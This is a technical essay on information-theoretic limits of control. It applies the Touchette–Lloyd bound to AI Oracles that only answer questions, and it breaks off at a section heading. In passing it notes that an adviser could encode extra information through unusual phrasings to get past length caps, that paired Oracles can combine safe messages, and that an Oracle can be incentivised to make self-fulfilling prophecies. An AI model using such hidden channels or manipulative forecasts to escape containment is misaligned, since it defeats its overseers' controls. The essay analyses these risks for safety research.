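# Information-theoretic limits on control and what they say about AI systems that only give advice

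## What is to be bounded, and the quantities needed

Information theory is the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) founded the field by showing how much information, measured in bits, a telegraph line or radio link can carry. Control theory studies how a device such as a thermostat moves a system towards a wanted state. A controller has to receive information about its system and send signals back, and several theorems relate the control it can exert to the number of bits it receives or sends.

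These theorems look useful for deciding how far to rely on a capable AI system that only answers questions, which writers on AI safety call an Oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle sealed so that only its answers get out. They observe that a problem remains because the answers affect the world. One remedy is to make the answers very short, at the extreme a single yes or no.

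In a case close to one of theirs, a funding agency has 1,024 research proposals and money for one. It asks an AI system which to fund, the system replies with a proposal's number, and the agency funds it. The reply carries at most ten bits. Does that figure limit what the system can bring about through the funded laboratory's growth and whatever the laboratory goes on to make?

### The advice channel

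Call the AI system the adviser and the agency the reader. Six letters then describe the case. X is the world before the question, including the true merits of the proposals. O is what the adviser observes of it, here the text of the proposals. A is the answer, U the action the reader takes, and X' the world afterwards. G is the adviser's goal, meaning whatever its answers in fact tend to promote. The main line runs

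X → O → A → U → X'

and G enters at A, because the goal selects the policy, the rule that assigns each observation a probability for every possible answer. Two side arrows matter as well. X also leads straight to X', since most of the world carries on whatever anyone advises, and X leads to U, since the reader knows things that the adviser did not supply. Written as probabilities, for a given goal g, the whole picture is

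p(x) · p(o|x) · p(a|o,g) · p(u|a,x) · p(x'|x,u)

The advice channel is the stretch from A through U to X'.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, use a shorter version. They start with a sensor and an actuator, merge the two into one controller, and write p(x) · p(a|x) · p(x'|x,a), where A here stands for their controller's state. The last factor now includes the reader. That is harmless as mathematics, but in an application p(x'|x,a) then depends on the reader's judgement, habits and legal powers, for which nobody has a specification. A policy is blind, or open-loop in control theory, if p(a|x) is the same for every x, and sighted, or closed-loop, if it varies with x.

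A designer can restrict only some of these arrows. Withholding documents or tools narrows X → O, and a fixed list of permitted replies narrows A. Training shapes G, but imperfectly. The reader's institution controls the arrow from A to U and can, for example, require a committee to approve every payment. Little can be adjusted after U, because once a payment has been made, its consequences depend on the world.

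### Entropy, information and capacity

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is largest when all are equally likely. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain entropy through the game of twenty questions. With four possibilities of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a player who asks about the most likely first needs 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average, which is exactly the entropy in bits. When the entropy is H bits, the best strategy takes between H and H + 1 questions on average.

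Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty when another variable becomes known:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

Here H(X|A) is the average entropy of X that remains after seeing A. If X is the roll of a fair die and A reports whether it is odd or even, three faces remain possible after the report, so the uncertainty falls from 2.585 bits to 1.585 and the report carries 1 bit about the roll. Mutual information is symmetric and never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so an answer with ten bits of entropy carries at most ten bits about anything.

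Conditional mutual information makes the same comparison for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(A;X'|X) = H(X'|X) − H(X'|A,X)

A coin lies on a table, showing heads or tails with equal chance. An adviser that cannot see it says "turn it over" or "leave it", again with equal chance, and the reader obeys. Whichever instruction A was given, the final side X' is heads half the time, so I(A;X') is zero. But anyone who saw the initial side X can predict the final side perfectly from the instruction, so I(A;X'|X) is 1 bit. Polyanskiy and Wu use the same arithmetic to show that two independent variables can become dependent once a third is known. In this case, it shows that advice can affect an outcome without steering, which means making a chosen outcome more likely than it would otherwise be. The adviser determines whether the coin is turned over, but because it cannot see the coin,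 it cannot make either side more likely to end up showing.

Channel capacity is the most mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve:

C = max over p(a) of I(A;X')

Suppose the adviser signals by laying a coin heads or tails up, and the reader misreads it 11% of the time. Without misreadings, the capacity would be one bit per signal. The misreadings reduce it by 0.5 bits, the entropy of a coin with an 11% chance of tails, which leaves half a bit per signal.

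Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

If p is a coin that always lands heads and q is a fair coin, the divergence is 1 bit. If the two are swapped, it is infinite, because a single tail rules out the always-heads coin. For a die that always lands on six, measured against a fair die, the divergence is 2.585 bits. In general, it is log₂(1/r) when p makes certain an event that has probability r under q. The mutual information I(A;X') is the average, over the answers, of the divergence of the outcome distribution after each answer from the overall outcome distribution.

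Last comes the data-processing inequality. If A depends on X only through O, then

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;O)

An adviser that learns only whether a die came up odd or even has 1 bit of information about the roll, and its answer cannot convey more than that, however it is worded.

It is tempting to apply the inequality downstream as well and write I(A;X') ≤ I(A;U), but that can fail. A good weather forecast shares a lot of information with tomorrow's weather even if nobody reads it, because both depend on today's. The side arrow from X to X' is doing the work. Holding X fixed removes it, and then the inequality goes through:

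I(A;X'|X) ≤ I(A;U|X) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ (number of permitted answers)

Forecasts that people read can both anticipate an outcome and influence it. In a toy market that Armstrong and O'Rourke simulate, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of what the Oracle predicts. A company on course to earn 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6. The agreement between forecast and profit comes partly from foresight and partly from the forecast's influence, and the unconditional I(A;X') includes both.

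### Counting the bits in an answer

The last term in that chain is easy to compute. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. If the adviser may also return a blank, there are three possible answers and the maximum is 1.58 bits. A choice among 1,024 options carries at most 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Free text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most about 8,300 bits, which corresponds to 10²⁵⁰⁰ different answers. That vocabulary size is realistic, since one of the models used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has 100,278 tokens.

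Limiting each answer does not limit the adviser as a whole, because answers can be combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a designer who trusts messages of up to five bits but needs a ten-bit answer, and so asks two Oracles for half each. Each Oracle chooses from 32 messages, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and knowing that each message is safe on its own does not show that the combinations are safe.

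Ordinary prose carries far fewer than 8,300 bits. Shannon noted that a teletype with 32 symbols can carry at most five bits per symbol, and that whether a source reaches this rate depends on the source. English falls well short because so much of it is predictable. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* that Shannon later put printed English at about 1 bit per character, against nearly 5 for random letters and spaces. They had a language model predict 925 stories written by people and measured 2.56 natural units per token, or 3.7 bits. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.74 bits per character for long texts by OpenAI's GPT-5, and 0.77 for human prose from Project Gutenberg. Scheibner and colleagues found that in web text the number of bits needed per character was still falling after 10,000 characters of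 context, so a long answer tends to carry less per token than a short one.

Text from models trained as assistants is even more predictable, at least when measured by the model's own probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits per token. In one series of training checkpoints, the branching factor on story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.17 during alignment training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a branching factor of 1.28 on science exam questions, with sampling settings that favour likely tokens.

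| Basis for the estimate | Bits per token | Bits in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 | 8,300 |
| Human-written stories (Zhong and colleagues) | 3.7 | 1,850 |
| GPT-5 prose, at 4.79 characters per token | 3.5 | 1,770 |
| Stories before alignment training (Yang and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1,010 |
| Stories after alignment training | 1.1 | 560 |
| Science exam answers, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.36 | 180 |

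The branching-factor rows measure how much the model's answer varies when the same question is repeated, which is H(A|O) if the question contains everything the adviser observes. An adviser with exactly one answer to each question would have H(A|O) = 0, but its answers could still carry a lot of information about what it observes, because I(O;A) = H(A) − H(A|O).

All the figures below the first row also describe writing habits. Entropy is an average over a distribution of texts, and an adviser could use a different distribution if that served its goal. It could then fit more information into 500 tokens by using phrasings that are rare in ordinary prose. A reader might notice, but a cap on length alone guarantees only the limit of 8,300 bits.

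### Four things a ceiling could cap

"What the adviser can bring about" has at least four meanings, and a limit in bits bears on them very differently.

Of these quantities, answer length directly caps only the number of distinguishable outcomes. For a given state of the world and a reader with settled ways of responding, an adviser with 1,024 possible answers can cause at most 1,024 different courses of events, but this limit doesn't restrict which ones they are.

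Another candidate is the reduction in uncertainty, H(X) − H(X'), which measures how much more predictable the world becomes. The Touchette–Lloyd bound concerns this quantity. The length of an answer does not limit it. If a reader with a hundred rolled dice always gets the advice "turn them all to six", following it removes 258 bits of uncertainty, although the advice has zero entropy because it never changes.

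Averages can mislead someone worried about a particular disaster, who will care more about the probability of that one outcome. An adviser might answer "no" 999 times in 1,000 and "yes" once, to a reader who takes some drastic step whenever the answer is "yes" and never otherwise. The entropy of the answer is about 0.011 bits. But when the answer is "yes", the probability of the step rises from one in a thousand to certainty, a divergence of almost ten bits. The reader's question had already specified the step in full, so the adviser only had to trigger it.

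Another quantity to bound is the value at stake, in money or lives. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it does not measure this value. Polyanskiy and Wu list among its basic properties that relabelling the outcomes one for one leaves it unchanged, so replacing a travel grant with a vaccine factory changes no entropy or mutual information. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of getting a message across. A bound on value therefore also needs a measure of how much better or worse one outcome can be than another, which has to come from knowing what the reader is able to do.

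## Deriving and computing the Touchette–Lloyd bound

### Forerunners in cybernetics

The idea that a controller needs a certain amount of information predates Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a version of it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct states a thing can take. He shortened the law to "only variety can destroy variety", a phrase reproduced in the Cybernetics Society's collection of his aphorisms. Suppose any of eight faults can occur in a machine, and the same repair applied to two different faults leaves the machine in two different conditions. An engineer who knows only two repairs has to use one of them on at least four of the faults, so the machine can end up in at least four conditions. To guarantee a single condition, the engineer needs eight repairs.

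Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law in that form and adds a constant K for buffering, the variation that a system absorbs with no help from a regulator. In terms of entropy, with X as the disturbance, A as the response and X' as the result, the law becomes

H(X') ≥ H(X) − H(A) − K

If the machine's faults are equally likely and there is no buffering, the right-hand side is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four conditions. Ashby (1958) related the law to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message, in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*.

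H(A) can overstate what a controller contributes. An engineer who knows all eight repairs and picks one by rolling an eight-sided die has three bits of variety but fixes the machine only one time in eight. I(X;A) is a better measure because it captures how much the choice of repair depends on the fault. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality uses I(X;A) where Ashby's uses H(A).

The other forerunner, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), considers a regulator whose response A, together with the state X, determines the outcome X'. It counts regulation as optimal when the entropy H(X') is as small as possible. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives two responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability to the response whose outcome is at least as likely overall would lower the entropy. But the entropy is already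 minimal, so all the responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator is a function from X to A.

Conant and Ashby call such a function a model of the system. A constant function qualifies, so the model can be very poor. For example, the advice to turn a hundred dice to six is optimal whatever they show, so the adviser doesn't need to look at them. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* makes a related objection. An optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first reconstructed the state and then chose its output from that, but the proof doesn't require it to reconstruct the state internally. Conant and Ashby also exempt optimal regulators that are more complicated than necessary. Their theorem doesn't quantify information, so it can't help determine how many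 bits an adviser would need.

### The inequality

*Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, a master's thesis by Touchette (2000) that Lloyd supervised, begins with a railway signalman. Two tracks meet at a junction that can connect only one of them to the line ahead. To prevent a crash, the signalman has to know which track the next train is on, which takes one bit of information per train, or three bits if there are eight tracks. If the builders merge the tracks permanently, the layout still directs every train onto the same line, but the signalman no longer needs to know which track each train is on.

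The inequality has one term for each of these ways of removing uncertainty. Lloyd had published a version of it in 1989, with a proof based on physics. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, stated and proved it for controllers, and their 2004 paper gave another proof and a more careful definition. For any policy, sighted or blind,

H(X) − H(X') ≤ B + I(X;A)

Here B is the blind term:

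B = max over q(x) and a of [H(X) − H(X'|a)], with X distributed as q

B is the largest fall in entropy that the adviser can produce by always giving the same answer, taken over all answers and all starting distributions q. Policies that choose an answer at random need no separate check, because they produce a mixture of the fixed answers' outcome distributions, and a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts. At least one fixed answer therefore reduces entropy by as much as the random policy or more.

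B depends only on p(x'|x,a), which describes how the world responds to each answer. For an adviser, that world includes the reader. I(X;A) depends on the starting distribution and the policy. For the hundred dice, B is 258 bits and I(X;A) is zero. For the junction with a switch, B is zero if the possible results are "through" and "crashed", because a fixed setting only turns uncertainty about the track into uncertainty about whether there is a crash.

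I(X;A) does not measure how the answer came to depend on the state. Touchette gives the example of a controller that never measures the system but calculates its present state from past knowledge. This controller counts as sighted because its actions share information with X.

### The proof from 2004

Touchette and Lloyd's later proof relies on the fact that a sighted policy is a collection of blind ones. Suppose an adviser can see a coin and tells the reader to turn it over whenever it shows tails. When it says "turn it over", it does exactly what a blind adviser that always says "turn it over" would do, except that the coins it faces all show tails.

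In symbols, Bayes' rule lets one write the distribution of outcomes as

p(x') = Σₐ p(a) Σₓ p(x'|x,a) p(x|a)

The inner sum is the result of always answering a when the starting distribution is p(x|a). B is the largest entropy reduction that any fixed answer achieves from any starting distribution, and p(x|a) is one of the starting distributions it covers. So for each answer a,

H(X|a) − H(X'|a) ≤ B

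Averaging over the answers, with weights p(a), gives

H(X'|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B

This is a statement about someone who knows which answer the adviser gave. The theorem concerns the uncertainty of everyone else, who sees only the outcome. Since knowing A can't increase the average uncertainty about X', H(X') ≥ H(X'|A), and therefore

H(X') ≥ H(X|A) − B

Subtracting both sides from H(X) reverses the inequality:

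H(X) − H(X') ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B

The argument uses no physics and makes no assumption about what the states are or whether the world responds deterministically. It does assume that one answer is followed by one change in the world. Touchette and Lloyd also treat continuous time and the control of chaotic maps, which need a modified inequality or further approximations.

Their proof from 2000 came out of thermodynamics. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a demon that watches the molecules of a gas and sorts them, apparently lowering the gas's entropy for nothing. The resolution treats the demon's information as part of the account, and Touchette and Lloyd do the same for a controller. They enlarge the system until it includes everything that interacts with X, so that the whole evolves one-to-one and its total entropy stays constant. If W is everything outside X, including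 the controller, then H(X,W) = H(X',W'), which rearranges to

H(X) − H(X') = [H(W') − H(W)] + I(X;W) − I(X';W')

A system can lose entropy either by passing it to its surroundings or by using up information they already contain about it. With a blind policy, I(X;W) is zero, so the system can lose entropy only in the first way. The first term of Touchette and Lloyd's bound is the largest entropy reduction that blind control can achieve, and the second is I(X;W). They don't say in this paper which starting distributions the maximum covers, which is an important omission.

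### One bit seen, one bit removed

Both papers use the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one bit when a second, controlling bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. The first bit corresponds to the coin, and the controlling bit to the choice between the two instructions, "leave it" and "turn it over".

Neither instruction on its own changes the entropy of the coin. A fair coin stays fair, and one that shows heads with probability 0.9 either stays the same or shows tails with probability 0.9. B is therefore zero. An adviser that can't see the coin and varies its instructions at random raises the entropy of a biased coin. If it gives each instruction with equal probability, the entropy of the 90% coin rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit.

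Suppose the adviser now sees a fair coin and says "turn it over" whenever it shows tails. The coin always ends up heads, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. The advice reveals the initial side, so I(X;A) is 1 bit. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0 + 1, so the bound holds with equality. Making the coin always end up tails would take the same 1 bit of information, because entropy doesn't depend on which side is up.

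Suppose next that the adviser misreads the coin with probability e. The coin then ends up on the wrong side exactly when the reading was wrong, so H(X') = h(e), where h(e) is the entropy of a coin with probability e of tails. The information is I(X;A) = H(A) − h(e). At e = 0.11, h(e) is 0.5 bits, and for a fair coin

- entropy removed: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits
- information in the answer: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits

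So the bound is still exact. Half a bit about the coin removes half a bit of uncertainty.

With a biased coin, the same rule and sensor can increase the entropy. Suppose the coin shows heads with probability 0.9. The sensor reads tails 18.8% of the time, so H(A) is 0.697 bits and I(X;A) is 0.197 bits. After the advice is followed, the coin is tails 11% of the time, compared with 10% if it had been left alone, so its entropy rises by 0.031 bits. This happens even though the advice carries information about the coin, because the rule follows the sensor and ignores the known bias. After a reading of tails, the coin is still more likely to be heads, with a probability of 53%, so no rule using this sensor does better than always saying "leave it".

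Errors can also occur on the reader's side. Touchette works through noisy actuation, in which the controller measures perfectly but its instructions sometimes have the opposite effect. If the reader does the opposite of what the adviser advises 11% of the time, a fair coin ends up with 0.5 bits of entropy, as it did with the faulty sensor. But the adviser's answer now carries a full bit about the coin, so the ceiling is 1 bit and the entropy reduction falls half a bit short of it. Unlike a poor sensor, an unreliable reader lowers the performance without lowering the bound, so a ceiling calculated from the adviser's information alone is the same for careful and careless readers.

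### Efficiency and tightness

Touchette measures how well a controller uses its information by the efficiency

η = [H(X) − H(X') − B] / I(X;A)

which the theorem keeps at or below 1. The fair coin has an efficiency of 1 with either a perfect or a faulty sensor. With the careless reader the efficiency is 0.5, and with the biased coin it is −0.16. The 2004 paper writes the numerator as the difference between the final entropies under blind and sighted control. That comes to the same thing when some blind policy removes B bits from the actual starting distribution, as it does for the coin.

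The proof contains two inequalities, and the gap between the bound and the actual result is exactly the sum of what they give away:

B + I(X;A) − [H(X) − H(X')] = {B − [H(X|A) − H(X'|A)]} + I(X';A)

The part in braces is positive when the adviser's answers, in the cases where it gives them, remove less entropy than the best fixed answer could remove from its most favourable start. This accounts for the careless reader's half bit. The coin is in a known state before each answer and an uncertain one after it, so each answer adds half a bit of entropy, when under B it could have added none.

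I(X';A) measures how much the outcome reveals about which answer the adviser gave. With the biased coin, it accounts for the whole gap of 0.228 bits. The coin shows heads 98.6% of the time after "leave it", but only 47% after "turn it over". The two answers lead to different probabilities of heads, and this difference adds to the uncertainty of anyone who sees only the outcome. Touchette and Lloyd show that when every answer removes the same amount of entropy, whether a blind or a sighted policy gives it, the bound is exact if and only if I(X';A) is zero.

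They use this condition to improve a controller. Suppose that a pointer is off centre by an unknown distance X, normally distributed with variance P. The adviser measures the distance with an independent, normally distributed error of variance N and tells the reader to move the pointer back by the amount measured. The remaining error is then the measurement error with its sign reversed, so its variance is N. Any fixed instruction only shifts the distribution, so B is again zero. The information in the answer is

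I(X;A) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

while the entropy falls by only ½ log₂(P/N). If P and N are equal, the answer contains half a bit and removes nothing, because the pointer ends up as uncertain as it began.

The remedy is to multiply the correction by P/(P + N), which is one half here. The same half-bit measurement now halves the variance, which lowers the entropy by half a bit and meets the bound exactly. The corrected position is independent of the advice. A measurement that rounds the position to the nearest cell of a grid needs no such scaling. If the pointer is equally likely to be anywhere along 8 centimetres and the adviser knows which centimetre it is in, I(X;A) is 3 bits, and moving the centre of that cell to the target removes 3 bits.

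### Guessing a five-bit string

With the coin, every bit of information can remove a bit of uncertainty. In most settings it removes less, as a small guessing game shows. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, each with equal probability, so H(X) is 5 bits. The adviser proposes a string and the reader types it in. If it matches the computer's string, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, the computer outputs the string it picked. The goal is to make the output as predictable as possible.

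A blind adviser can do no better than name one string other than 00000, say 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, never 11111, and each of the other thirty strings in one case out of 32. Its entropy is

(2/32) log₂ 16 + (30/32) log₂ 32 = 4.94 bits

An adviser that sees the first digit can copy it and fill the other places with ones. It now guesses correctly for two of the 32 strings, so the output is 00000 in three cases, and the entropy falls to 4.85 bits. If it sees two digits, the output is 00000 in five of the 32 cases, and the entropy is 4.64 bits. In general, if the adviser sees k digits, up to four, the output is 00000 in 2ᵏ + 1 cases.

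A fixed guess other than 00000 merges the guessed string with 00000 and leaves every other string alone. Merging two states removes at most one bit of entropy, and it removes the full bit when the computer picks only between those two strings, with equal chances. The blind term B is therefore 1 bit, although the best blind policy removes only 0.06 bits when all 32 strings are equally likely. The last column below gives the lower bound on the adviser's information that an observer could infer from the fall in entropy, using the theorem rearranged as I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(X') − B.

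| Digits seen, equal to I(X;A) | H(X') | Entropy removed | Upper bound, B + I(X;A) | Information the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 | none |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 | none |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 | at least 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | at least 4 |

Even if an adviser knows three of the five digits and uses them as well as the game allows, the fall in entropy doesn't prove that it has seen any of them. If it knows four digits, the fall proves only that it has at least 1.17 bits of information, when it actually has 4. A low number in the last column is therefore not evidence that the adviser knows little.

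The theorem limits the total reduction in output entropy, not the reduction from each bit. The first digit lowers the entropy by 0.09 bits, while the fifth lowers it by 2.83 because it turns a guess that is right half the time into one that is always right. This is consistent with the theorem because the reductions in the earlier rows are below the limit.

The bound also does not guarantee that information will help. An adviser that sees all five digits and proposes the string with every digit flipped never makes a match. Its answer carries five bits of information about the computer's string, but the output is as uncertain as it was at the start.

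An observer can get a better estimate in two ways. The first is to record the answers as well as the outputs. The averaged inequality in the proof then gives I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(X'|A) − B, which avoids the loss from I(X';A). When the adviser has seen four digits and proposes 10111, for example, the output is equally likely to be 00000 or 10110. Every other proposal also leaves two equally likely outputs, except 00001, after which the output is certain. H(X'|A) is therefore 15/16 of a bit, and the guaranteed information rises from 1.17 to 3.06 bits.

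The other way is to change the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same adviser guesses correctly every time and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, which implies at least 3 bits of information. A test can thus reveal much more about an adviser when it uses cases in which the adviser's knowledge is enough to determine the outcome.

### Why the blind term covers every starting distribution

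B is 1 bit in the guessing game, even though no blind policy can remove more than 0.06 bits from the distribution the computer really uses. The inequality would be false if it used the best blind policy for the actual situation instead, though that would be the more natural comparison.

A harsher variant of the game shows why. A correct guess still produces 00000, but after a wrong guess the computer outputs one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the computer picks either 01111 or 11111 with equal probability, so H(X) is 1 bit. An adviser that sees the first digit always guesses correctly, so the output is always 00000 and the entropy falls by 1 bit.

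A blind adviser facing the same two strings is right half the time. The output is then 00000 with probability one half and otherwise one of 31 strings, with an entropy of 1 + ½ log₂ 31 = 3.48 bits. So the best blind policy raises the entropy by 2.48 bits. If that figure could stand in for B, the sighted adviser's reduction would be at most

−2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits

which would mean that even the sighted adviser had to leave the output less predictable than the original string. In fact it removes a whole bit.

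The mistake is in the distribution used to compute B. The proof applies B to p(x|a), the distribution that remains after the adviser's observation, so B has to cover that distribution too. Once the adviser has seen the first digit, it knows which of the two equally likely strings it faces, and a fixed answer then leads to an output that is certain, with no rise in entropy. In this variant the true blind term is 0, because a fixed guess never lowers the entropy, whatever the starting distribution. A wrong guess always leaves the output uniformly distributed over the other 31 strings. With B = 0 the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0 + 1, which holds with equality.

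Touchette's thesis contains an apparent counterexample of the same kind. A particle is equally likely to be in any of N positions along a box, and a piston can compress either half. If the particle is in the half being compressed, it ends up in a single known position at that end of the box. If it is in the other half, it spreads out over the whole box. With N = 16, the initial entropy is 4 bits. Always compressing the left half leaves 2.83 bits, a reduction of 1.17. A controller that knows which half the particle is in compresses that half every time, so the particle is equally likely to end up at either end. This leaves 1 bit, a reduction of 3, using only one bit of information. Adding that bit to the blind reduction of 1.17 gives only 2.17, so the theorem seems to fail, both here and for every other N above 6.

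But if the particle is already known to be in the left half, compressing that half removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits with no further observation. With 3 bits as the blind term, the bound is 4 bits, and the controller is under it.

In the box example, one bit of information improves on the best available blind policy by 1.83 bits. The theorem limits the improvement to one bit per bit of information only when the comparison is with acting blindly from the most favourable start imaginable, which may be one that never occurs without the observation.

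Touchette points out that for a particular starting distribution, the maximum need only cover p(x) and the distributions p(x|a) that the policy produces. The figure of 3 bits for the box comes from those distributions. Restricting the maximum this way can give a lower ceiling, but it requires knowing what the controller observes and how it responds, since these determine p(x|a). Someone who knows only how the world responds to each answer has to use the full maximum.

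## Applying the bound to an adviser

In Touchette and Lloyd's model, a controller works like a switch. Each setting selects one table of probabilities for how the system moves from its present state to a later one. For an adviser the settings are the possible answers, and the table for an answer a combines the reader's response with whatever the world does next:

p(x'|x,a) = Σᵤ p(u|a,x) p(x'|x,u)

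The first factor covers the reader's means and whatever the reader knows about x without the adviser's help. In the theorem, the reader is therefore part of the system under control, and the controller is only the rule that picks the answer.

A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because of how its readers respond. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answer proves correct has an incentive to make such a prophecy, and it can do so because people read its answer.

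If an answer is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible answers, and

I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ 2ᴸ = L

The first inequality is exact when the state of the world fully determines the answer, and the second when all the answers are equally likely. Putting L into the Touchette–Lloyd bound gives

H(X) − H(X') ≤ B + L

A yes-or-no adviser can therefore add at most 1 bit to the blind term B, and an adviser that picks one of 1,024 options can add at most 10 bits. An adviser that has observed fewer than L bits about the world can add at most the number of bits it has observed, because I(X;A) ≤ I(X;O).

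The length of the answer can also affect B, because B is a maximum over the permitted answers and a longer format permits more of them. Two stock phrases might both be harmless, but free text includes every possible message of the permitted length.

### What the blind term contains

The blind term B measures the most that any fixed message could do, so it grows with the reader's powers. If the reader can only turn a coin over, B is zero. If the same adviser writes for an agency whose orders a million people follow, B can reach a million bits.

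B also includes what readers find out for themselves. Suppose a million households have each left the oven on or off, with equal chance, and all of them receive the message "if your oven is on, turn it off". Every oven ends up off, which removes a million bits of uncertainty. Together, the households used a million bits of information, which they got by looking at their own ovens. The message would have been the same whether the ovens were on or off, so I(X;A) is zero and the whole reduction falls under B.

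The same applies to general knowledge. A text that explains how to make a vaccine is a fixed message if the recipe works in every possible state of X. An adviser that discovered the recipe may have given its readers an ability that nobody had before, yet its answer has no mutual information with X. A modeller could instead treat the right recipe as one of the unknowns in X. Identifying the one that works among a million equally likely candidates would then take about 20 bits. The division between the blind term and the adviser's information therefore depends partly on what the modeller treats as uncertain.

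Calculating B requires knowing how the reader would respond to every permitted message from every starting distribution. A designer could attempt this for a list of 1,024 answers, but 500 tokens of free text allow about 10²⁵⁰⁰ messages.

For a system with N states, B is at most log₂ N bits, because no message can remove more entropy than the system can hold. But H(X) can't exceed log₂ N either, so a ceiling of log₂ N + L excludes no possible result. If some message would lead readers to put the system into one standard state, B equals log₂ N, and the bound then holds for any adviser, whatever it does.

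### A flood warning

One million households in a town each toss a coin to decide whether to stay or leave. Their whereabouts have an entropy of 10⁶ bits. If the authorities broadcast "leave" and everyone obeys, the entropy falls to zero. The authorities need no forecast to do this, so a blind policy removes all 10⁶ bits.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of flood, so that lives depend on the forecast. One fills the town and harms everyone who stays, while the other hits only the roads out of town and harms everyone who leaves. The adviser may send either "leave" or "stay", and all the households obey. X consists of the million coin tosses and the kind of flood, for a total of 1,000,001 bits. X' records which households come to harm.

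An adviser that always sends "leave" makes the coin tosses irrelevant, but the kind of flood still determines whether everyone in the town is safe or everyone comes to harm. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the message removes 10⁶ bits. No fixed instruction can do better from any starting distribution, because the uncertainty about the flood always carries over to the outcome. B is therefore 10⁶ bits.

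An adviser that knows which flood is coming can send the right instruction every time. The outcome is then certain, and the entropy falls by 1,000,001 bits. The answer carries 1 bit about X, so the reduction equals the bound, B + 1.

| Policy | Entropy removed, in bits | Average number of households that come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| No broadcast | 1 | 500,000 |
| Always "leave" | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
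| The right instruction every time | 1,000,001 | 0 |
| The wrong instruction every time | 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 |

The blind broadcast accounts for almost all the entropy reduction but prevents no harm on average, because it only replaces scattered losses with an even chance of losing everyone. The forecast adds one part in a million to the reduction and saves 500,000 households on average.

Perfect obedience is an idealisation, and two mistaken alerts give some idea of how far real behaviour is from it. Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025) explains that an evacuation order for residents near the Kenneth Fire went to nearly 10 million people in January 2025. The county had meant it only for residents of Calabasas, Agoura Hills and the West Hills community of Los Angeles. In January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with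 an instruction to seek shelter at once.

Accounts of the response in Hawaii differ. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony on behalf of the US Federal Communications Commission, described widespread panic. The Christian Science Monitor's *False missile alert raises questions about preparedness* reported that students ran for buildings and drivers left their cars on a highway to shelter in a tunnel. But most respondents to a survey described in the University of Georgia's *Don’t panic* did not take shelter immediately, and instead looked for more information and watched what others were doing. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the official correction and found many people trying to check whether the alert was real. Later tweets included complaints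 that nobody knew how to shelter from a missile.

Partial obedience reduces the entropy figures quickly. If one household in five ignores "leave" and keeps to its coin toss, 90% of households still leave, but the broadcast removes only 531,000 bits of uncertainty about their whereabouts. The blind term is a little higher, about 570,000 bits, because it is calculated for the most favourable starting distribution. B is still more than half a million times the forecast's one bit.

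### Stakes and direction

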